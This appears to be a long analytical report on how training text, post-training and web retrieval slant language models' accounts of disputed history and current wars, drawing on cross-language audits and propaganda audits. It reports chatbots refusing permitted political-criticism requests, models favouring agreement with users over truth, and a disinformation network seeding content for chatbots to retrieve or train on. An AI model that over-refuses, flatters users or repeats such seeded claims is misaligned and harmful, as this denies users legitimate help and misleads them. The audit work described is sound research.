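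Training only on old text therefore doesn't teach a model to distinguish the period's viewpoints. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) points out that 1930 is only the cutoff of talkie's corpus, which also includes older texts. A user who wants Basu's view of Macaulay will probably get a better answer from a modern model given a clear description of Basu. That answer may still be a caricature, since Underwood and colleagues found that modern models exaggerate the features most foreign to them, producing too many "thees" and "thous" and overly pious women.

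### Later text, modern judges and small models

Later text is hard to keep out of these corpora. An early version of TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, correctly described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the likely source to the journal of the US House of Representatives. The library catalogue dated every volume to 1789, when the series began, so later volumes passed the filter. Talkie picked up information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations, despite a classifier meant to catch later text. Known later text makes up at least 0.04% of the Polish corpus, and possibly as much as 0.38%.

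A later attitude is harder to spot in the training text than a wrong date. If talkie's corpus includes a 1960 preface that condemns an earlier war, the model may absorb some of that judgement even if it never names an event after 1930. Luo and colleagues say their tests could miss leaked values of this kind.

Post-training can also introduce modern attitudes. The talkie team used old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias to teach the model to converse, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score its answers during further training. The team accepts that this makes the model somewhat anachronistic. A mild answer from talkie about empire might reflect what Claude rewarded rather than what people wrote in 1930.

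Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of TypewriterLM's example answers by building each one only from words in a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words. But Claude wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples, and a modern model helped choose which answers to keep. Models that only continue text avoid this influence, but they can't be questioned in the usual way.

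The models' small size may be the biggest limit on using them to study accounts of war. In the test of historical events, a model had to give the year and at least one correct detail that the question didn't mention. For events before each model's cutoff, talkie's chat version did this 34.5% of the time, the best version of TypewriterLM 6.2%, and TimeCapsule never. A model that recalls so little of its own period would seldom reveal later knowledge either, so the low leakage scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the models lack such knowledge.

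TimeCapsule's failure also casts doubt on how its developers interpret its odder answers. Given the word "computer", it wrote about an enlarged right lung. Grigorian and Yaghoobian link calculation to lungs through statistics on death and disease, and treat the answer as a clue to how Victorians connected ideas. But the model may just have drifted into the style of the medical texts that make up 7% of its corpus. A small model can reproduce prejudice more easily than it can explain a war, because prejudice often takes only stock phrases, while an explanation needs names, dates and causes in the right order.

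### How readers respond

Models can invent fluent text, which is a problem for anyone who treats their output as historical evidence. Grigorian and Yaghoobian showed two literature scholars ten genuine Victorian passages and ten written by TimeCapsule. The scholars mistook genuine passages for machine writing 45% of the time. One scholar identified every machine-written passage, but the other judged four of them genuine, including one that seemed "boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian".

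Yakura and colleagues tested whether talking to such a model changes what people think of the past. They randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to chat with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and try to predict how it would complete sentences on moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people today and people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

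Both groups at first rated people of a hundred years ago above people today. After the session with talkie, the average rating for people a hundred years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, which closed the gap. With GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group. The share who thought people valued morality less today than a century ago fell from 61% to 41% with talkie, and from 54% to 50% with GPT-5.5.

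The researchers describe the effect as correcting an illusion, because earlier work found that people wrongly believe morality has declined. But opinion polling barely existed a century ago, so it's hard to know whether the new ratings are more accurate. Many participants asked talkie about women's rights, race and homosexuality, and its answers on those subjects may have lowered their opinion of how kind and honest people of that era were in general. Yakura and colleagues warn that the model extends a partial written record and can't establish what people in 1930 believed, but participants seem to have treated its answers as evidence of those beliefs.

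The effect may not last, since the researchers measured it only minutes after the session. They also can't attribute it to the cutoff alone, because talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in size, style and ability as well. The version of talkie trained on modern web text would allow a closer comparison. Participants also knew that they were talking to a historical model, whereas someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a war gets no warning about its sources.

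## Tests of deployed models on disputed history, by language and country

Because outsiders can't search the text used to train ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, researchers look for signs of one-sided text in the models' answers. They usually ask a model the same question in two languages. Models draw more heavily on text in the language of the question, so if an answer about China's government is more favorable in Chinese than in English, the Chinese training text was probably more favorable too.

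This comparison involves asking the same model the same question in different languages. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for the Aegean islands dispute, in Greek and Turkish. *Same question, different history* (2026) uses it for inventions that more than one country claims.

### What else could cause the difference

Changing the language of a question also changes other things that can affect a model's answer. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do, even without government involvement. Wikipedia's language editions, which are written by volunteers, also cover the same conflicts differently, according to earlier research cited in *Framing War Across Languages* (2026). Translation can make a question slightly friendlier or more hostile. A developer that does most of its post-training in English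 may produce a model that is even-handed only in English. A model may also infer the user's nationality from the language and adjust its answer to suit. Ortu and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback makes models favour agreement with the user over truth.

*The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) had models act for invented states that stood in for real powers, in English and in Turkish. Training text alone could not explain the results. If the content of Turkish text had driven the answers, the European Union's stand-in should have become more coercive in Turkish, but it became less coercive, and the language made no difference to Turkey's stand-in. The direction of the shift also depended on the model. Llama 4 tended to take a harder line in Turkish than in English, while Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to take a softer one.

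If models favor the user's own country because they flatter users, the bias should appear in every country, but if it comes from repeating controlled news, it should appear mainly where the government controls the press.

### Chinese and English answers about China

In November 2023, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and 191 questions that were not about China, each in Chinese and in English. They translated every answer into the other language, so that readers could compare both answers in the same language without knowing which had come from the Chinese question. Nine research assistants then picked the answer that reflected better on its subject. They picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time when the subject was China, and 52.8% of the time for the other questions, which is no different from guessing.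 This makes it unlikely that answers translated from Chinese just sound warmer, because that would have affected every subject.

The 75.3% figure measures how often the Chinese answer was kinder, not how much kinder it was or whether it was true. A model whose Chinese answers were always slightly kinder would score 100%. A model that repeated party slogans in a quarter of its Chinese answers, and otherwise answered identically in both languages, would score only about 62.5%.

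The researchers then ran a larger test with model judges and 828 questions about six countries. The judges rated the Chinese-language answer about China as more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Poor Chinese is an unlikely cause, because the larger model in each family was presumably better at Chinese but showed a bigger gap. Chinese answers also tended to be more favourable to Russia and North Korea, though not for every model, and showed no clear pattern for the United States and Britain. Training text that praises governments friendly to China would explain this better than an attempt to please Chinese users. Each company's models had a judge from the same company, but a correction based on human ratings hardly changed the results.

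To check whether the pattern also held for real questions, Waight and colleagues used 822 Chinese-language requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese.

Half of the requests about Chinese politics in the WildChat sample were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or something for work, and 30% were for information or an opinion. A slanted answer may therefore end up in a document whose readers don't know that a chatbot wrote it.

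### Press freedom in 37 countries

Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Georgia and Denmark. Each country's media probably supply much of the text in that language about the country's politics. The restriction excludes widely shared languages such as Arabic and Spanish.

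Researchers asked four models 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed almost no difference between languages, while the GPT models tended to be slightly less favourable in the national language. The researchers note that competition between media outlets can create demand for negative news.

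This result counts against simple flattery as an explanation, because a model that flattered everyone would praise Denmark's government in Danish too. The model could still be adapting to users more subtly, by imitating what people in each country usually say about their leaders. But it would have learned that from text, and censorship affects what people write as well as what newspapers print.

The pattern did not appear when the researchers used the same languages, such as Turkmen, to ask about the United States and China, so it isn't a general effect of using those languages. The pattern held when they compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. But countries with little press freedom may also differ from the others in wealth, in how much their people publish online and in how openly they criticise anyone. A correlation across 37 countries can't separate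 the effects of these differences from the effect of press freedom.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that "no single piece of evidence is decisive" and that each result could have a more harmless explanation. They argue that state control of the media best explains the results taken together. They have no commercial model trained without state-influenced text for comparison. They also note that a company could hide the language gap without removing the influence, for instance by translating every question without users knowing. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they add that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence the models.

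By the time the study came out in 2026, the models it tested were obsolete, so the researchers repeated the tests on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, every model still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. GPT-5.5 showed the same relationship with press freedom.

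The old and new percentages aren't directly comparable because the repeat dropped every question that a model refused in either language. The original study kept these questions, and a refusal usually lost to a full answer in the other language. In the six-country test, the repeat dropped 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the larger test, according to *Cross-National Audit*, GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of questions and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. The new figures no longer reflect refusals, although these also keep information from users.

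These questions are all about governments and leaders, mostly current ones. They can reveal a leaning that might affect how a model describes a war, but they don't test whether its account of a particular war is accurate.

### Death tolls in two languages

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes against Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes against Kurds from an academic database of organised violence. They asked ChatGPT how many people each strike had killed, 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the group attacked. Asking for a number avoids much of the difficulty of comparing tone across languages. Their main results are for GPT-3.5 and don't describe current chatbots.

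The estimates averaged 34% lower (±11 points) in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower (±12 points) in Turkish than in Kurdish. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny the strike or describe a different event when asked in the attacker's language. It did so 50 times in Hebrew and seven times in Arabic, and 52 times in Turkish and never in Kurdish. When the researchers asked more broadly what had happened, the Arabic answers mentioned children being killed six times as often as the Hebrew answers did. The Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones.

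The researchers checked news reports and found that Arabic news gave roughly the same death tolls as the database, which relies largely on international media. GPT-3.5's estimates were higher than the Arabic reports whether it was asked in Arabic or Hebrew, which suggests that it wasn't just repeating each side's casualty figures. Its Hebrew estimates were lower than its Arabic ones, and so were closer, on average, to the recorded tolls.

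Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model answered questions about particular strikes with figures from deadlier, better-known attacks or with cumulative totals. For instance, many answers in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes mentioned 13 Turkish soldiers killed in a cave. That figure probably came from the killing of 13 Turkish captives by the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, reported in February 2021. Kang and Choi traced this kind of error to words that often appear together.

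Gaps in the training text may explain the denials better. The researchers found a death toll in Turkish news reports for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. If the Turkish training text also left out most death tolls, GPT-3.5 had little information to use when someone asked in Turkish. The news database didn't cover Hebrew or Kurdish, so the researchers couldn't compare the two sides' media in either conflict.

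Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated a small part of the test with GPT-4, using ten strikes from each conflict, and found differences in the same direction. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on later models. Chupilkin cites the study but tested agreement with statements about the war in Ukraine rather than death tolls. Steinert and Kazenwadel also warn that they may have chosen the conflicts most likely to show a gap, because language divides the two sides so clearly.

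### Transylvania in four languages

Romania and Hungary's disagreement over the history of Transylvania illustrates how hard it is to interpret differences between a model's answers in different languages. The region belonged to Hungary until the end of the First World War and then became part of Romania. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, tested 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English on 14 statements, including one that Transylvania's population was predominantly Romanian in 1918. A professional medievalist helped word the statements.

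The most common answer across all models and languages supported the Romanian position. In Hungarian, agreement with that answer was only 0.38, which is consistent with five of the 13 models giving it. Census figures can settle part of the question, but the answer also depends on where one draws Transylvania's borders and whether a modest majority counts as "predominantly". Answers varied much less by language on better-documented matters. Models agreed almost perfectly across languages that Romania's wartime Antonescu government was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust.

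Cocu and colleagues attribute the Hungarian result to Hungarian training text, but they didn't examine any, and a model that adjusted its answers to Hungarian users would give the same result. Training text explains one of the Russian results even less well. In Russian, about two models in 13 (an agreement score of 0.15) agreed that the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to the population's welfare were "irrefutable". Russia isn't an obvious party to that dispute, and a slightly stronger Russian word for "irrefutable" might have changed the answers.

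The models' answers also changed between runs in the same language. When Cocu and colleagues ran the yes-or-no questions four times, the answers stayed the same in only 75% of cases in Hungarian and English, and 81% in Russian. A single answer that differs between languages is therefore weak evidence that the language caused the difference. The researchers also instructed the models not to answer "It depends", which forced them to take a side even on whether the Treaty of Trianon, which confirmed Hungary's loss of Transylvania, was a "historical injustice". That question is partly a value judgement.

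### Factual and revisionist accounts of 500 events

Ortu and colleagues compared models' answers with written accounts of the events rather than with answers in another language. Their dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, covers 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a revisionist one promoted by a government or movement. They tested five medium-sized models in 11 formats, first with neutral requests and then with requests for the revisionist version, such as a social media post defending a country against "false accusations". The table gives the share of answers that at least two of the three model judges did not rate as closer to the factual account.

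| Model | Neutral request | Request for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The researchers call the results in the second column a systemic failure, and the results do show that anyone can easily get a polished denial of an atrocity. But because the prompts asked for one side's position, the responses are weak evidence of what the models treat as true.

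The neutral figures don't measure revisionism alone either. One request asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, without naming the Kyshtym disaster, in which a waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals. Soviet officials hid or played down the disaster, but one model made a different error and invented a burst dam that swept away villages. The figures also include answers that the judges considered mostly factual, with some hedging or small errors.

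Rates for individual countries are even less reliable. Iran had the highest rate, but it was based on only one event. Seven countries account for 84.2% of the events, and the other 38 countries and regions have about two each. Among the better-represented countries, Germany had a rate of 11.4% and Russia 12.2%, even though the dataset includes many Nazi and Stalinist distortions. Ortu and colleagues suggest that well-documented crimes have clearer accounts in training text, and that public disputes produce rebuttals that models can learn from. This would fit the theory that a one-sided corpus does most harm when it contains no competing account, but the researchers did not examine any training text.

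Ortu and colleagues decided which account was factual and wrote both versions from scholarly and archival sources, mostly English-language or Western ones. No professional historian took part. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of events and sources reflects their own perspectives, and have released all the pairs so that others can challenge them. They gave priority to "historically or currently controversial regimes" and left out some well-known cases, such as Turkey, because the dataset already covered genocide denial. The dataset therefore doesn't allow an even comparison of how models treat different governments' official histories.

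Judging answers against one factual and one revisionist account works for facts that some people deny, but not for claims that historians still contest. The judges marked an answer down for false balance if it treated the two accounts as equally valid. This category made up 44.7% of the judges' scores for Grok-3-mini answers that strayed from the factual account. Treating both accounts as equally valid is a fault when the evidence settles the matter. But when historians disagree about causes, a balanced answer may be the accurate one, and this scoring would still penalise it. The category also included answers that presented opposing views because the request had asked for them.

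### Training text or direct control

Comparing languages can't reveal a slant that is the same in every language. If a developer trained a model to defend one government whatever the language, the gap between languages would be close to zero. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only about 59% of comparisons, but *Model Audit* explains that the English answers were already strongly pro-China. They described the country's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", an official Chinese phrase.

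*Cross-Model Audit* therefore compared the models with each other in the same language. It treated each of nine models in each of two languages as a player in a tournament and estimated each player's strength from the comparisons it won. A player with strength a beats a player with strength b with probability a / (a + b). DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages, with about 40 times the strength of the average player, so it should beat an average player about 98% of the time. An older DeepSeek model, R1, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions that Waight and colleagues asked.

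Other Chinese models behave similarly in both English and Mandarin. The company NewsGuard tested five of them on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low cost open source AI models*. The models repeated the claim or avoided the question 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin.

Chinese training text alone probably doesn't explain the slant. American models also learned from such text, and in the training experiment by Waight and colleagues, scripted news affected English answers less than Chinese ones. Direct control is a more likely cause, whether through post-training, filtered training text or rules about what a chatbot may say. The Chinese government can regulate DeepSeek, and chatbots in China have refused questions about subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang since 2023. But the answers alone don't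 show whether a law, an official or a cautious company caused the slant.

An earlier DeepSeek model gave more mixed results. For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and the French model Mistral in March 2025 to rate countries and leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. In English, however, it rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights, and it rated Taiwan and Japan above the other countries and regions in the survey. The researchers suggest that Western reporting in DeepSeek's training text explains this. Mistral did not favour the French president, Emmanuel Macron, so the models did not all show a home-country bias.

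When DeepSeek was asked about Xi, its visible reasoning included a need to avoid "commentary on domestic policies". Its answer then declared that "we resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership". Chang and colleagues say that this exposes a guardrail, a restriction built in by the developer. The reasoning is better evidence of control than the answer alone, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer, and this passage doesn't show who set the restriction.

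Chang and colleagues also tested whether a favourable view of a leader leads a model to accept false claims. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard each leader. When told to take a more favourable view, the models agreed more with flattering falsehoods, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears. Because the researchers assigned these views, the result may only show that the models played their roles consistently. It doesn't show that a leaning learned from newspapers would have the same effect.

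American companies' choices also affect political answers. Waight and colleagues cite xAI's acknowledgement that a change to its software had steered its chatbot, Grok, towards a particular political topic. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, ran tests in Australia on ten models from six companies, one of them Chinese. It asked the models for political criticism relating to five countries that restrict speech and five freer ones. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones.

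Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused one request on the stated grounds that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. A model may learn about such laws from its training text, but applying them to a user in Australia looks more like a result of post-training. Results from two Google models support this interpretation. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests, while Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers about Xi and all five about Cambodia's king.

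When a developer releases a model's versions from before and after post-training, researchers can separate the causes more directly by asking both versions about the same events. A slant that appears only in the finished version must come from post-training, while one already present in the earlier version comes from the training text, which the developer may have chosen or filtered. Ceron and colleagues made this comparison for broad policy issues, but it would be just as useful for a disputed war.

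## Tests of chatbots on the war in Ukraine and other current wars

A chatbot that repeats a false claim about the war in Ukraine may have learned it in training or found it through a web search. Headlines seldom distinguish between the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes the report behind its headline, which came from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In the quoted sentence, NewsGuard accuses the network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which refers to search rather than training.

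A company can quickly stop its search tool from using a website, but a claim learned in pretraining stays until the company trains the model again, and it can affect answers that involve no search. Auditors have to switch web search off to find out what a model has learned. The best-known audits of chatbots on the Ukraine war left search on, so they measured a mixture of what the search tool found and how the model judged it.

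### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. According to Meduza, the sites publish no original content. The network launched in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an American Sunlight Project estimate that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

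NewsGuard believes that the network writes for AI models rather than for human readers, a practice known as LLM grooming. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, suggests as a motive that Russia has no globally competitive model of its own, so its government can only try to influence the leading chatbots through the text they use. NewsGuard's view is plausible, but the number of articles doesn't prove it, because copying takes little effort whoever the intended reader is.

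In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, and seven of the ten cited the network's own articles, according to The Daily Declaration (2025). The citations show that search tools were finding the articles, but not whether any of the text had reached a training corpus. Articles from a network that floods the web could well end up in both search results and training data.

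Researchers had audited chatbots on the war before the finding that made the network famous. *Stochastic lies* (2024) compared Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat on common Russian disinformation narratives and found major differences in accuracy between them. Averaging results across ten chatbots hides such differences.

### Audits that count Russian sources

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, measured how often chatbots cite Russian sources. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 prompts about the invasion in five languages, and almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for manipulative ones, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently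 cite Russian propaganda sources*.

A citation is evidence that a chatbot retrieved a source, but it doesn't show how the chatbot used it. A chatbot might link to a Russian news agency to report what the Kremlin said or to rebut it. An answer with no Russian link might still repeat a Russian claim that the model learned in training or found on another site.

The same caution applies to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that campaigns on national security. It reports that major AI platforms usually cite propaganda that serves the interests of America's adversaries when asked about international conflicts. This finding depends heavily on which outlets FDD labels as propaganda. The memo's list of countries whose state media are freely available includes Turkey, an American ally in NATO, alongside Qatar, Russia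 and China.

However, FDD convincingly attributes the pattern to paywalls and blocks on AI companies' programs. These also reduce the amount of independent news in training corpora, so one commercial cause may be skewing both what models learn and what they retrieve.

In June and August 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six chatbots for news from sanctioned outlets. These included RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets that the European Union blocked in 2022. Three of the chatbots, which The Insider names as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, complied. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026), they gave full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after opening web pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions.

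OECD's *AI Chatbots Circumvent EU Sanctions on Russian State Media* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, treats this as a way to get around the law. The finding concerns access, not training, and it shows little about what the chatbots treat as true, since the user asked for RT's account and received it under RT's name. A reader who wanted to compare the two sides' versions of a battle might make the same request.

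### Lurid claims from a sanctioned organisation

Demos, a British think tank, scored how chatbots' answers handled false or disputed claims, not just which sources they cited. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the Demos researchers took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but its founder was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian paramilitary group Wagner. The researchers put the claims to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral in English, French and German.

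The models rejected or debunked the claim in some way in 52% of the answers. In 16.6%, they endorsed it, repeated it uncritically or treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. In 30.9%, they discussed the topic without mentioning the sanctioned source behind the claim.

In one failure, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited an article by the foundation as evidence for the claim that Ukraine processes the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. In another, Mistral Small 3.2 cited the foundation to support the claim that cryptocurrency mining by people close to President Volodymyr Zelensky was draining Ukraine's power grid.

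These citations suggest that the models found the articles by searching, though a model can also produce an organisation's name from its training. The researchers' explanation is that hundreds of small technical details make the foundation's pages appear where they shouldn't. They worry that companies now sell advertisers a similar service, called generative engine optimisation, to try to get brands into chatbots' answers, and that a government could use the same methods.

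OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 Mini was a retired model, available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model from its finished product, which has built-in reasoning and checks. The 16.6% figure therefore applies to five particular models, several of them small or old, and is not an estimate of what users of the main chatbots see.

### Two more reassuring results

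NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment by the American broadcaster and NewsGuard. They chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025, and wrote two English questions about each, one neutral (such as "did this happen?") and one that assumed the event was real. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, which had web access.

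The chatbots debunked false claims roughly three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots corrected the false premise.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. Even on this generous test, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than either, although Google's debunked most of the claims and Bing's failed on most.

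Retrieval may have caused some of the chatbots' mistakes. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sites may have misled it, or some claims may have received so little independent reporting that Claude found few other sources to rebut them with. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, supports the second possibility. It found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

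In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) summarise a much larger study they published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December. Their system automatically wrote questions, some from documented Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected almost 90,000 answers, about three from each model per question.

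Under 10% of answers aligned with a narrative the Kremlin was promoting, even when the question concerned that narrative, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions. When a model presented the Kremlin's perspective, it questioned that perspective more than half the time. The models sometimes cited sites in the Pravda network but cited reliable news far more often. Since the answers included citations, these figures again reflect the effects of both training and retrieval.

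### Why the percentages differ

The studies seem to contradict one another more than they do, because they counted different things.

| Test | Where the questions came from | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| ISD, described by Maristany de las Casas | Topics related to the invasion | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | Almost 20% |
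| Demos, described by Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | Endorsing, repeating or legitimising the claim | 16.6% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran | Failing to debunk fully | About 25% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news | Aligning with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Differences in scoring alone can explain much of the gap between the last two rows. A chatbot might answer that reports conflict and it can't say who shelled the monastery. Under NPR's rules, that answer fails to debunk the claim but doesn't clearly align with the Kremlin. In the Demos study, a third of answers discussed the topic without mentioning the source. These could count as harmless or as failures, and counting them as failures raises the rate from 16.6% to 47.5%.

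Caveats raise a similar problem. In NPR's test, Meta AI wrote that a French magazine had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine had published no such report, and the story came from a video that imitated the magazine. The response included a caveat that Meta AI had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. NPR didn't count this as a debunking. Google objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses from its products had given users helpful context and links.

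Greene and Shapiro used three measures, and a different model did best on each. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with Kremlin positions.

Question wording matters at least as much. The ISD's manipulative questions produced more than twice as many Russian citations as its neutral ones, so an auditor could halve or double the overall figure by changing the mix of questions. The choice of subject has a similar effect. Demos chose claims that one of its partners called "lurid", which few people would ask about unless they had already heard them.

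Suppose a model repeats propaganda in 10% of its answers about propaganda claims and 1% of its answers to other questions about Ukraine. If one in a hundred user questions about Ukraine is about a propaganda claim, the overall rate is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.1%. An auditor who asked only about propaganda claims would report 10%. Both figures would be correct, with 10% applying to people who want to check a false claim they have just seen and 1.1% to people asking about the war in general. The first group is smaller but probably needs a good answer more.

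In their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), Greene and Shapiro say that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale. They also criticise the opaque way earlier auditors wrote their questions, which is the stronger objection. Lack of scale can't be the whole explanation, because a small sample makes an estimate less certain but doesn't consistently raise it. Choosing the most striking falsehoods and the most leading questions does consistently raise the estimate.

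NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots, which gave 180 answers. If these were all independent, a result of 75% would have a margin of error of about ±6 points. But the answers concern only 15 narratives, and the chatbots may fail on the same ones. If all the answers about each narrative were the same, the margin would be about ±22 points. The true margin is somewhere in between, so the difference between NewsGuard's 33% in 2025 and NPR's 25% in 2026 doesn't show that chatbots improved.

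They may have done so anyway. The models and the falsehoods both changed greatly in those 16 months. Companies also had well over a year to respond to the publicity about the Pravda network before Greene and Shapiro published. Such a response would lower the rate for the network's best-known claims but might not help with new ones.

Tests in one language can also miss a slant that appears in another. NPR asked its questions only in English. Riddle reports that the ISD found little difference between languages, but the ISD tested only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, none of which is a main language of the war. Waight and colleagues' results on China suggest that a Russian slant should be strongest in Russian, and one smaller audit included questions in Russian.

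### Facts treated as matters of perspective

That audit comes from Policy Genome, an organisation founded by Ihor Samokhodskyi. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026), published on the European Leadership Network's website, describes putting seven questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex. Samokhodskyi explained in the Kyiv Independent that each question was asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions covered Russian disinformation narratives, such as the claim that Ukraine staged the massacre in Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022.

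The four Western chatbots answered 86 to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright. But in 5 to 19% of cases they presented a clear fact as a matter of competing perspectives. When asked who provoked the conflict, one answered that it "depends on one's perspective".

Each chatbot gave 21 answers if it was asked the seven questions once in each of the three languages. In that case, 5% is one answer and 19% is four. Because 19% and 86% add up to more than 100%, at least one chatbot must have given an answer that was counted both as correct and as treating a fact as a perspective.

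Whether a chatbot is wrong to present several views depends on the question. The evidence establishes that Russia invaded Ukraine, and Samokhodskyi cites the European Court of Human Rights and United Nations investigations for Russia's role as the aggressor. Presenting this as one opinion among several creates false balance. But a question about whether the invasion was "provoked" can also be about its causes, such as how far NATO's expansion influenced the Russian government's decision. Informed people disagree about that, including some who regard the invasion as plainly illegal. A good answer would state that Russia invaded and then describe the disagreement about causes. A test that scores the whole answer as right or wrong can't distinguish such an answer from an evasive one.

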